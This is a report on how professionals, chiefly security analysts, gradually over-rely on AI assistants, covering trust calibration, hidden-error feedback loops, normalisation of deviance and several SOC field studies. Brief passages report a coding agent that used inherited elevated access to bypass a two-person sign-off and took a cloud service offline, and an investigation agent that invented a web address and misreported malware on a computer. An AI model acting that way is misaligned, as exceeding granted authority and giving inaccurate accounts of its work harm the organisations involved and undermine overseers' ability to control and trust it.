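# Gradual over-reliance on AI assistants in professional work

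## What is delegation drift, and when is it over-reliance?

Delegation drift occurs when people gradually hand more work to an automated assistant, or accept more of its work unchecked, without explicitly deciding to do so. For decades, researchers have studied how pilots, ships' crews and factory operators rely on machines. The same question now arises in other professional work, where AI assistants summarise documents, write code and sort security alerts, and the people who used to do that work approve or correct the results.

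Security work provides an example. A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Its monitoring software raises an alert when, say, someone logs in from an unusual country or a laptop contacts an unknown server. An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether to dismiss it, investigate it or pass it on. Suppose the team gets an AI assistant that reads the logs around each alert, summarises them briefly and proposes a verdict. In the first month, one analyst opens the raw logs behind every summary before she accepts it. By the sixth month, she opens them for perhaps one summary in ten. No rule has changed, and she probably couldn't say when she decided to check less.

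This is drift, but it isn't yet clear that anything has gone wrong, because the drop in opened logs has two possible explanations. She may have learned from checking several hundred summaries that the assistant is nearly always right about routine alerts, in which case reopening the logs each time would waste her morning. Or she may have stopped paying attention to the summaries, and would now approve a wrong one as readily as a right one.

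### Trust and reliance

Delegation means giving the assistant a task, or the authority to act, that the person would otherwise keep. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job. An analyst delegates some reading when she asks for a summary, but she delegates a decision when she lets the assistant close an alert.

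Whether she delegates depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still cites, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting the summary or letting the assistant act. The review links the two through a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

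Workload, time pressure and a person's confidence in her own ability can all change how much she relies on an assistant, even when her trust in it stays the same. If the alert queue doubles between the first month and the sixth, the analyst will open fewer logs even if her opinion of the assistant hasn't changed. So researchers can't infer reliance from a survey about trust, or trust from a record of what people do.

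Reliance also needs a tighter definition than "she accepted the output". *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance as

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

where $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation, $y^{H}$ is the human one (here, the verdict the analyst would reach alone) and $a$ is the final decision. In words, it is how often the decision follows the AI when the two disagree. The cases of agreement drop out, since an analyst who approves a verdict she would have reached anyway hasn't necessarily relied on anything.

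Two analysts with the same approval rate can have different values of $\gamma$. Suppose each approves 90 proposals out of 100 and never rejects one that they would have agreed with alone. The first would have agreed with 80 of the proposals on her own, so she gave way in 10 of 20 disagreements, and her $\gamma$ is 0.5. The second would have agreed with only 60 and gave way in 30 of 40 disagreements, which makes 0.75. Ordinary work leaves no record of $y^{H}$, because the analyst usually reads the summary first, and after a few months she may not form a verdict of her own at all.

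### When reliance becomes over-reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as either accepting output that is wrong or delegating where delegation is inappropriate, a two-part definition common in the field. It distinguishes over-reliance from overdependence, a longer-term pattern in which people substitute the system for their own judgement and learning. For example, an analyst who accepts a wrong summary on her second day has over-relied on the system, but her skills can still be intact.

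*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the opposite failure, under-reliance, as rejecting correct advice. Relying appropriately therefore requires telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. Parasuraman and Riley made a similar distinction in a 1997 paper on automation generally. They used "misuse" for overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglect of automation that could have helped. They noted that disuse commonly follows from false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. By that definition, a manager who blames an analyst for not checking 400 summaries a day may be the one at fault.

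The first half of the definition of over-reliance leaves unclear whether accepting a wrong answer always counts. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two standards that researchers often mix up. Under outcome-graded reliance, accepting a recommendation is appropriate if the recommendation was correct. Under strategy-graded reliance, deferring is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, whatever the outcome in the individual case.

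Suppose the assistant gets 95 routine alerts out of 100 right and the analyst, working alone, gets 90. If she always defers, she accepts five wrong verdicts. These are five cases of over-reliance under the outcome standard but none under the strategy standard, because deferring was more likely to be right each time. The paper argues for the strategy standard because an outcome depends partly on luck. That seems right for judging a person's policy, but the wrong acceptances still matter when counting uncaught errors, and most of the evidence on over-reliance consists of such counts.

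Comparing accuracy isn't quite enough either, because some errors do more harm than others. A single wrong verdict on an intruder in the payroll system may be far worse than five wrong verdicts on spam emails. Tomašev and colleagues list several relevant properties of a task, including how severe a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. The analyst can also let the assistant go first and then check its work, an option that the simple comparison omits.

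Whether delegation counts as over-reliance also depends on whether it is judged by the worker's interests or the institution's. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker chooses how much to delegate and how much to verify. A choice that is rational for the worker can still lower the quality of the institution's output, and delegation improves that quality only when it is combined with sufficiently reliable verification. This result comes from a model, not from workplace measurements, but it does show that an analyst can over-delegate without being careless or mistaken about the assistant.

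### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the assistant's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust", which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them "distrust", which may lead to disuse. A team's trust in an assistant can shift from too little to too much over several months.

Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution as well as the right overall level. A large change in what the system can do should produce a correspondingly large change in trust. Trust should also be specific to a function and to a time. The assistant might be excellent on phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) but poor on stolen administrator accounts. An analyst with a single, general impression of it will probably base that impression on phishing, because she sees more of it, and apply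 it to stolen accounts too. Her trust may even be correct on average. If the vendor replaces the underlying model overnight, six months of experience with the old one may be a bad guide to the new one.

### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what nobody flagged

Over-reliance produces two kinds of errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up. The SOC analyst commits one when she approves a summary that describes a real break-in as a routine software update.

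An error of omission is missing something because the assistant didn't flag it. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See describe, is an example. The automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The reduced monitoring behind such errors is usually called automation complacency. People watch a system less because it usually works.

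Errors of omission are harder to track than errors of commission, which leave a record of a proposal and its approval. If the assistant ranks an alert so low that no analyst opens it, there is nothing to approve or reject, and the approval rate doesn't change. A team could have excellent figures for everything the assistant proposed and still not know what it left out.

### Why a rising approval rate proves nothing alone

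Even for the proposals that people do see, the approval rate is a weak guide to over-reliance. Suppose the assistant makes 100 proposals in the first month, 70 of them correct, and the analyst approves 70. In the sixth month she approves 90 out of 100. Whether this is good news depends on how many of those 100 were correct, which the approval log doesn't show.

| | Correct | Approved | Fewest possible wrong approvals | Most possible wrong approvals |
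|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Sixth month, assistant has improved | 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Sixth month, assistant is unchanged | 70 | 90 | 20 | 30 |

If the number of correct proposals has also risen to 90, the extra approvals may all be justified. If it is still 70, at least 20 of her 90 approvals are wrong, however skilled she is. In general, when there are more approvals than correct proposals, the number of wrong approvals is at least the difference.

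The justified case deserves some suspicion too, because an approval rate that matches the share of correct proposals doesn't show that she approved the right ones. If 90 of 100 proposals were correct and she approved 90, she could still have approved all ten wrong proposals and rejected ten good ones. An analyst who picked 90 at random without reading them would approve nine wrong ones on average. In the first month, when 70 were correct, 70 random approvals would include 21 wrong ones on average.

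Both readings of drift can be true. The assistant has improved and the analyst has stopped checking its work, and for now the improvement hides her inattention. To separate the effects of improvement and inattention, someone has to find out which proposals were wrong and whether she caught them, for instance by planting known mistakes.

### What can drift

Over the same months, the tasks the analyst hands over and the authority the assistant holds can change, along with how closely she checks its work.

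Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, use "delegation drift" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a change in when people consult the AI. At first people try a problem themselves before consulting it, but they consult it earlier and earlier, until they do so before any reasoning of their own. The analyst who once asked for help with odd alerts now begins every alert by reading the AI's summary. Kuhn and colleagues write mainly about learning and offer this as a hypothesis to test. In the main experiment they cite, participants used a machine-learning decision aid over repeated rounds and became less likely to overrule its incorrect predictions as the rounds went on. That is over-reliance by the outcome standard, although the aid made predictions and was not a generative assistant like those that now draft alert summaries.

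*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) distinguishes the delegation people intend from the delegation they enact, and notes that "verification" can mean anything from glancing at one passage to independently working out the answer again. A team whose policy requires a human to review every alert may therefore keep recording those reviews while each one shrinks from ten minutes to ten seconds.

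Authority is what the assistant may do without asking. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes defining drift as an expansion in the agent's range of tools, actions or resources that no new grant of authority accounts for. Software could apply this definition to an agent's activity records. For example, if an agent that had only read files wrote to one, that would count as drift if nobody had approved the change. The definition catches expansion on the agent's side, but it would miss an analyst who clicks "always allow" on twenty separate occasions, because each click is an explicit approval, even though nobody decided that the assistant should hold all twenty permissions together.

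An AI agent can also gain authority by inheriting a person's access. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, at Amazon in 2025, a coding agent assigned to fix a bug inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the required two-person sign-off, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. In other cases, supervision lapsed while the system still performed as expected. Since incident databases record failures, they can't show how often people relax their supervision and nothing happens.

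The three kinds of drift can happen separately. The analyst might hand over more kinds of alert while checking each summary as carefully as ever, or check less while the assistant's permissions stay fixed. But the drifts compound when they happen together. If the analyst skips a check when the assistant can only draft a verdict, a colleague may still catch the mistake. Once the assistant can close alerts or disable accounts by itself, the same skipped check lets the mistake take effect.

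## Why does reliance grow without anyone deciding that it should?

Several processes could take an analyst from opening every log to opening one in ten. Some are forms of learning, others are lapses of attention, and at least one occurs more in the team than in the individual. They can all happen at once, but different checks would disappear first depending on the process, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

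### Learning from success

The simplest explanation is that experience teaches her that the assistant is good. Suppose she begins with no idea how reliable it is and treats every value between 0% and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she then checks $n$ outputs and finds no errors, her estimate of its reliability should be

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After 50 clean checks, that gives 51/52, or about 98%. Checking less from then on is hardly reckless.

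However, fifty clean checks are weaker evidence than they seem. An assistant that gets 2% of its outputs wrong has a 36% chance of producing 50 correct ones in a row ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$), and one with a 5% error rate has about an 8% chance. The estimate also applies only to the kind of work she checked. If 45 of the 50 alerts were phishing emails and five concerned stolen administrator accounts, her estimate for stolen accounts should be 6/7, or about 86%.

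If people learn this way, their reliance should rise as they verify successes and fall when they catch mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction. Psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions alone and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, in two of them or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. When students learned the correct answer after every conversation, the chatbot persuaded 95% of them in the fifth if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four.

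People do respond to a track record if they can see one, but much of the change was downward. In disagreements during the first four conversations, the always-right chatbot's success rate rose from 80% to 95%, while the half-right one's fell from 77% to 54% and the always-wrong one's from 56% to 35%. Jones and colleagues had expected students to start out wary and gain trust, but concluded that they started with high trust and lost it when they saw errors. This doesn't fit well with the account in which the analyst's trust builds up over months. Professionals may well start out more sceptical than students, and five short conversations can't show what happens over half a year, but the result is a reason not to assume that growing reliance reflects growing evidence.

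*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of people who use chatbots in daily life, found that they kept returning even though the chatbots were unreliable, because their sense of being able to do more outweighed the errors. This suggests that use can grow without people learning much about accuracy. It isn't evidence of over-reliance, since someone can keep using a chatbot and still check everything it produces.

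### Errors that nobody sees

An analyst can only learn from the errors that she finds. Suppose the assistant handles 200 alerts a month and gets 2% of them wrong. If she checks all 200, she finds four errors on average. If she checks a quarter of them, she finds one and three go through. What happens next depends on how she treats the 150 alerts she didn't check. If she counts them as correct, which is easy to do when nobody has complained about them, she sees one error in 200 and puts the error rate at 0.5%. The assistant seems to have become four times better. This creates a feedback loop:

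1. She checks fewer outputs.
2. She finds fewer errors, because the rest are in outputs that nobody opened.
3. She counts the unchecked outputs as correct, so the apparent error rate falls.
4. The lower rate seems to justify less checking, which takes her back to step 1.

The table gives monthly averages for this assistant, on the generous assumption that a check always catches an error.

| Share checked | Errors found | Errors missed | Apparent error rate | Chance of finding no errors that month |
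|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 25% | 1 | 3 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.2% | 67% |

By the last row, she finds nothing at all in two months out of three, although the assistant hasn't changed.

The apparent error rate is the true rate multiplied by the share she checks. Suppose the true rate is 2% and she follows the sensible-sounding rule of checking in proportion to the apparent rate, so that she checks everything at 2% and a quarter at 0.5%. Once she is down to checking a quarter, the apparent rate is 0.5%, and a quarter is the right amount under her rule. The same holds at a tenth or any other level, so her figures will seem to support whatever amount of checking she slips into. For the amount to keep falling, she has to react more strongly than the rule requires or have some other reason to cut back, such as a busy week.

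The same arithmetic can hide a decline in accuracy. If an update doubles the true error rate to 4%, the assistant makes eight errors in 200 outputs a month. If she checks a quarter of the outputs, she finds two of the errors. Dividing by all 200 outputs gives an apparent rate of 1%, half what she saw when she checked everything. She could avoid the mistake by dividing by the 50 outputs she checked, which would give 2% before the update and 4% after it. But that only works if she picked the 50 at random. If she opens only the alerts that look odd, she learns nothing about errors in the ones that look fine.

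The idea that people count unchecked outputs as correct is a hypothesis, but the experiments support a similar claim, that people who get no feedback often fail to adjust to a bad assistant. When Jones and colleagues repeated their first experiment without revealing the correct answers, the always-right, half-right and always-wrong chatbots persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students in the fifth conversation. In a third experiment, they randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and ended with a question that each student had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, 67% of students abandoned the right answer if the chatbot had always been right until then, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% did if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

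In the group without feedback, though, reliance stayed roughly the same from one conversation to the next, which fits a self-confirming level of reliance better than steadily increasing reliance. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also cites work by Lu and Yin, who found that people with limited feedback adopt rules of thumb that can lead to either over-reliance or under-reliance.

She may also check and still miss the error. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, more participants believed an answer was correct than said they could prove it. The gap ranged from 9 to 17 percentage points and was widest on a multi-step probability problem. An analyst may likewise open the log, feel satisfied and record a success she hasn't verified.

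### Habituation, complacency and rare errors

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated many times. An analyst reads the first box that asks her to confirm a verdict, but by the four-hundredth she clicks before she has taken in the words. If habituation drives the growth in reliance, her attention should fade as she sees more boxes, whether the assistant is good or poor. Some of it should return if the box changes its appearance or she comes back from a holiday. Earned trust predicts neither effect, and records of code review offer one way to distinguish between the two explanations.

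In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. On this account, complacency needn't involve laziness, because people with too much to watch spend less time on the part that usually works without them. Experts are susceptible too, and practice alone doesn't overcome it, although people monitor automation better when its reliability varies over time. In a security operations center, the theory predicts that checking will be weakest at the busiest hours and with the most consistent assistant. Much of the early work came from aviation, where the task is to notice that an instrument or a system has failed. Judging a fluent summary is a different task, so the theory is better supported for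 cockpits than for AI assistants.

A better assistant also makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect. In visual search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After a long run of finding nothing, they tend to give up sooner and to want more evidence before they report a target. An analyst looking for wrong verdicts is in a similar position, although reading a summary isn't quite like scanning an image.

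This doesn't mean a worse assistant would be safer. Suppose she catches 90% of errors when the assistant gets 40 out of 200 alerts a month wrong, but only 60% when it gets four wrong. She misses four errors a month with the bad assistant and 1.6 with the good one. She is much less vigilant with the good assistant, but the team is still better off. The danger is that the remaining errors are the serious ones, or that the assistant gets worse and her vigilance takes a while to recover.

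### The price of a check

If it takes five minutes to read the logs behind a summary, checking 200 summaries a month takes nearly 17 hours. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes cross-checking as a trade-off that improves reliability but uses up scarce attention. Kuhn and colleagues argue that people hand over mental work based on a judgement about effort and benefit, that they rarely make this judgement deliberately, and that the convenience of generative AI tilts it towards handing over more. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may accept output without properly verifying it when a task demands more time or thought than they have, and describe over-reliance as typically unintentional.

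If the analyst weighs the effort of checking against the harm a mistake could do, they would be expected to check less when the queue grows or the log server slows down, and to keep checking where mistakes are serious. There is some evidence for both. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experimental work in which people relied on an AI more when its output took more effort to check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports, from interviews and written answers, that 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers and 51% said they did so selectively, often because the stakes were high, as with a university essay.

 

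Those figures are self-reports, and people may remember checking more often than they did. Most of those who didn't verify seemed to lack the knowledge to do it, so they would have had to learn the subject first.

People might keep making quick checks even as their trust grows. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that chatbot users can often look up a fact or ask for the answer again within seconds, and raises the possibility that they check answers out of habit, however much they trust the chatbot. If so, a team that made the raw logs available in one click might keep more of its checks than a team that told its analysts to be suspicious.

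Managers can also make checking harder. If a team leader has already counted the 17 hours as saved and assigned the analyst more alerts, she can't check the assistant's work without falling behind. The monthly figures include closed alerts but usually leave out careful checks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models this gap between worker and institution.

### Asking the assistant first

Kuhn and colleagues hypothesize that people consult the AI earlier and earlier. A plausible cause is the time and effort it takes to think a case through first. Forming her own view of an alert takes the analyst a few minutes, which seem wasted if she and the assistant agree 19 times out of 20. Once she stops doing it, she has no view of her own that a wrong verdict in the summary could contradict, so she finds fewer errors and the assistant seems even more reliable. Over time, she may also lose some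 of her skill at assessing alerts.

Experiments support the claim that the order matters. According to work cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, forcing people to engage with a task before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also gave way less often when they were more confident. Without feedback, about 90% of them gave way on questions where their average confidence had been 23%, compared with between 38% and 48% on questions where it had been 95%.

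Confidence also seemed to help them tell good arguments from bad ones. The first conversation always concerned a question that the student had felt sure about. When the chatbot disagreed with the student on that question, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 57% if it was arguing for a falsehood. On the questions that students had felt least sure about, it was no more persuasive when it was right. The researchers measured confidence and didn't assign it, so the confident students may simply have known more. Every student had also committed to an answer before the conversation, which an analyst who starts with the summary hasn't done. These results don't show that people begin to consult AI earlier in their tasks over months of work.

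### How a shortcut becomes the standard

Teams drift as well as individuals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarises it as departures from norms becoming ingrained in an organisation through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture.

Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. NASA had been finding O-ring damage on shuttle flights for years. Engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F, but it was 36°F at liftoff. A presidential commission described managers who had broken rules to keep to the schedule, and Vaughan began her research expecting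 to confirm that account. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls discovering in the thirteenth month that the supposed violations she had chosen for close study complied with NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

The mistake built up over many flights. When a shuttle came back with damaged seals, engineers reviewed the damage, made a fix and formally accepted the remaining risk. The next shuttle also came back, and if its seals showed somewhat more damage, NASA compared that with what it had accepted last time rather than with the original standard. Vaughan called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

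A SOC could follow the same path. Suppose the team checks 10% fewer summaries each month than the month before. After a year it checks 28% of what it used to, though no single month looks like a change of policy. New analysts learn the current practice as normal. If this is what drives the drift, comparing the team's work with its original written procedure should reveal an obvious gap that a comparison with last month would barely show.

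The analogy isn't perfect, because NASA formally approved each step, though nobody approved the steps as a whole. The shuttle case is therefore closer to standing permissions granted one at a time than to an analyst who skims. Vaughan's account of Challenger is well supported, drawing on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and the investigation into the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, in which she took part, reached similar findings. But we can't tell from two disasters how often teams take such shortcuts without harm, and applying the idea to AI assistants is still an argument by analogy.

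### When checking less is the right choice

Much of this makes reduced checking sound like a weakness, but it is often good sense. A check is worth making when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check catches the error, $L$ is the harm the error would do and $c$ is the cost of the check.

Suppose that 190 of the analyst's 200 monthly alerts are routine, and a wrong verdict on one takes an hour to fix. The other ten involve administrator accounts, where a wrong verdict takes 500 hours to fix. The assistant gets 2% of each kind wrong, and a check takes five minutes and always catches the error. Skipping a check therefore adds an average of 1.2 minutes of repair work for a routine alert, which is less than the check would take, and 600 minutes for an administrator alert. She should check only the ten administrator alerts,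 which takes 50 minutes a month instead of the 1,000 needed to check all 200. The errors she misses take an average of 228 minutes a month to fix, so the team still saves about 12 hours. Her log would show that she accepted 95% of verdicts unchecked, which is the right rate in this case.

The amount of evidence she needs depends on the stakes. For routine alerts, skipping the check is worthwhile as long as the error rate is below one in 12. If she starts from the uniform prior, 50 clean checks leave only about a 1% chance that the rate is higher. For administrator alerts, the rate has to be below one in 6,000, and she would need about 6,000 clean checks, or 50 years at ten alerts a month, before her estimate fell that low.

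The argument for checking less therefore fails if the analyst learns the error rate on routine alerts and applies it to serious ones, if her estimate counts unchecked outputs as correct, or if it dates from before the vendor changed the model. Unlike most office work, her job also involves attackers, and anyone who finds out which kinds of alert nobody opens has a reason to trigger them. When the harm falls on customers or colleagues, the analyst may also leave it out of $L$.

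Checking only the summaries that look suspicious is an unreliable way to catch errors. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so a wrong summary may look no more suspicious than a right one.

The value of $d$ can also fall without her noticing. The assistant makes an error in the ten administrator alerts she still checks once every five months on average. If complacency means she catches only 40% of these errors, the expected loss is 60 hours a month, five times what she saved by skipping the routine checks.

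## What have security teams handed over after months of use?

Few researchers have watched security analysts work with an AI assistant for months at a time. Those who have mostly found that analysts handed over reading, lookups and writing, while a person still closed the alert. It is much harder to tell from their records whether that person kept checking as carefully as at the start.

### Ten months of questions at eSentire

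*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses the questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, which monitors its clients' networks around the clock and supported the research together with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Just over half of the analysts were in the grade that handles initial triage, and all had three to five years of experience except three interns. They volunteered after an announcement on the company's Slack and used the model however they liked, in a browser.

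GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, so it couldn't open an alert, look up a user's history or close anything. Analysts could only delegate what they could copy into a text box, and company policy barred them from pasting in confidential data.

Analysts' use of the AI grew from fewer than 10 queries a day between May and August 2023 to over 30 a day in January and February 2024, with 3,090 queries in all. Part of the growth came from new users, since the number of active analysts rose from 4 in May to 18 in July and 25 in February. But the average user also asked more. If the daily figures are averages, users in July asked fewer than 18 questions each that month, and those in February asked more than 34.

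That average combines very uneven use. The researchers grouped analysts by total queries and found 34 low users, 10 moderate users and one heavy user, who sent about 600 queries, roughly a fifth of the total. The growth came mainly from 11 people. Thirteen of the low users stopped after a month or two, most without any sign of frustration, but three left after something seemed to go wrong. One had just received two wrong answers in a row, and another had just had a request refused by the model. Two other analysts ran into apparent errors and carried on for months. If people who dislike the tool leave, average use among the rest will rise even if nobody's trust has changed.

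The most common task, at 31% of queries, was understanding or writing commands. For example, an analyst pastes in an unfamiliar line of code that someone ran on a laptop and asks what it does. Another 22% of queries asked the model to write or polish text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned scripts, program code or search patterns. The rest covered things like malware, email rules and log searches. Most conversations were short, and three-quarters of those with more than one query had only two or three.

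Singh and colleagues matched 93% of the analysts' queries to a task, skill or area of knowledge in NICE, a standard American list of what cybersecurity jobs require. The analysts were therefore asking for help with the core of their work, where any loss of skill would matter most.

Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for one, and those requests came from just seven analysts. The researchers conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and made the decisions themselves. They are surely right that analysts closed the alerts, because GPT-4 could not.

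It's less clear who formed the judgement. When an analyst asked what a command did, the model often also inferred its purpose, pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended a next step, so she could get a verdict without asking for one. The researchers categorised the questions but not the answers, and they had no data on how accurate the answers or the investigations were. The logs show what analysts asked, but not whether they checked the replies. The 4% is also an average over the whole ten months, so requests for verdicts could have risen from 2% to 6% in that time.

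The analysts also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations behind current models and, unlike later assistants, couldn't search the SOC's logs. The low share of verdict requests may partly reflect this limit, since it made little sense to ask whether a login was malicious when the chatbot had no access to the user's other logins.

### Tools built inside a company's SOC

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants with more access to a SOC's own material. The team placed two doctoral students in the SOC of a multinational company for what it calls six months, though it dates the research to between July and November 2025. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a workshop paper also by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, evidently describes the same deployment, since the lead researchers,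 the tools and several quotations are the same. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

The students first worked as analysts themselves and then built three tools with the team:

- A query builder turned a request in plain English into a search of the company's logs, which analysts otherwise had to write in a specialised language.
- A root cause tool read the alerts and logs from an incident and drafted an account of what had happened and why.
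- An asset tool looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security software, and drafted an email to whoever was responsible for each one.

All three produced a draft for someone to use or correct. The early drafts weren't very good. The query builder filled in generic or made-up values because it couldn't take in the details of the alert, and the analysts complained. They used it more often after the students added a box for pasting in logs and the SOC's director told the team to contribute examples of their own searches. Reliance grew after the tool improved, and a manager had explicitly decided to improve it, so this increase doesn't look much like drift.

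Requiring someone to approve new access can keep an assistant's authority from growing unnoticed through repeated use, as it did with the asset tool. To do the whole job, the tool had to call the company's internal systems by itself. The company's AI governance team hadn't approved that, and further discussions didn't produce an approval, so analysts kept doing part of the work by hand.

According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They considered whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar outputs, and whether the tool saved more effort than it took to check. A tool that makes the same mistake every time would still pass the consistency test. The researchers relied on field notes, meetings and conversations and didn't count how often analysts checked, so we can't tell whether they checked less in November than in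 August.

Some of the analysts' remarks suggest how reliance might develop. One new recruit said they started their investigations with the root cause tool and used it regularly. This resembles a habit that worries Kuhn and colleagues, which is consulting the AI before doing any reasoning of one's own. But a new recruit has no earlier way of working to gradually abandon, and may learn the job this way from the start.

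Another analyst didn't use the tools every day, but said they helped "with things I don't know". In their workshop paper, Hahn and colleagues take similar remarks as a sign that analysts used the tools as companions and didn't depend on them. That may be so, but analysts are least able to spot mistakes on subjects they don't know, so even occasional use could involve a lot of over-reliance. A month after the students had left, two of the three analysts asked said the tools were still in use. This is weak evidence that use persisted, and it doesn't show whether analysts checked the tools' output.

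### An agent that investigates and drafts the report

Banstola, Irving and colleagues built and studied the agentic companion from the 2026 fieldwork at a different SOC, in a large university (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). Two of them had also worked on the company study. As in that study, two doctoral students joined the SOC as analysts. The students stayed for about 14 months and offered their software, the Companion, to other analysts for the last four.

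When an analyst gives the Companion a ticket number, the Companion reads the alert, searches the logs, traces the network address to a device and its owner, consults outside services that rate suspicious addresses, and drafts the closing report. It can only read from the SOC's systems, so it can't disable an account or close a ticket. The analyst decides what the alert means and files the report under her own name. Most of the SOC's analysts were students. The managers gave access only to the more experienced ones, to reduce the chance that someone would miss a mistake. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through the Companion between 29 April and 31 July 2026, and three of them ran 100 of those.

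This hands over much more than asking GPT-4 to explain a command does. The analyst used to copy an address between several systems, choosing each lookup based on what the last one showed. Now the software chooses the lookups and she reads the result. If it skips an important one, she may not notice.

For the first four weeks, analysts hardly used the Companion, an AI assistant. It reported its lookups in words, and analysts wouldn't accept them even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating the queries by hand. On 28 May, the researchers began attaching a screenshot of each page the Companion had consulted. Over the last four weeks measured, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets, with a peak of 65% in one week. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

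Delegation clearly rose, most likely because checking became quicker. An analyst can glance at a screenshot faster than she can repeat a search. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers had no comparison group and only three tickets from before the change. They also introduced a new report layout in July, and weekly use depended on who was working.

A screenshot can confirm that a lookup happened and what it returned, but not that the Companion drew the right conclusion. In one case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their own internet address. Password-stealing malware also uses such sites, so the alert included a link to an example of that malware for reference. The Companion looked up the example in a public malware database and reported it as though it were on the computer. A screenshot of that database entry would have been genuine,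 but it wouldn't have shown that the computer was infected. The analyst disagreed with the Companion and closed the ticket as benign.

### How closely did the analysts check?

Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the report that the analyst filed. Analysts used the full draft on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63, and wrote the report from scratch on 10. The median draft scored 96.7% for similarity in wording to the final report. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it mentioned the same addresses and devices as the draft, so the median score is less impressive than it sounds.

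Other signs suggest that analysts did some checking. They added their own screenshots to 51 tickets, so they had probably opened at least one source. On 12 tickets, they filled in details that the Companion had failed to find. But they sent it a follow-up message on only 17 tickets, and asked for raw evidence six times. They usually started the Companion, waited for its draft, and then either used it or didn't.

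In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web address that it had made up. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. The researchers take this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant, but it shows only that one analyst read one report closely. To find out how often analysts missed such errors, the same tickets would have to be investigated again without the Companion, which the researchers suggest as future work.

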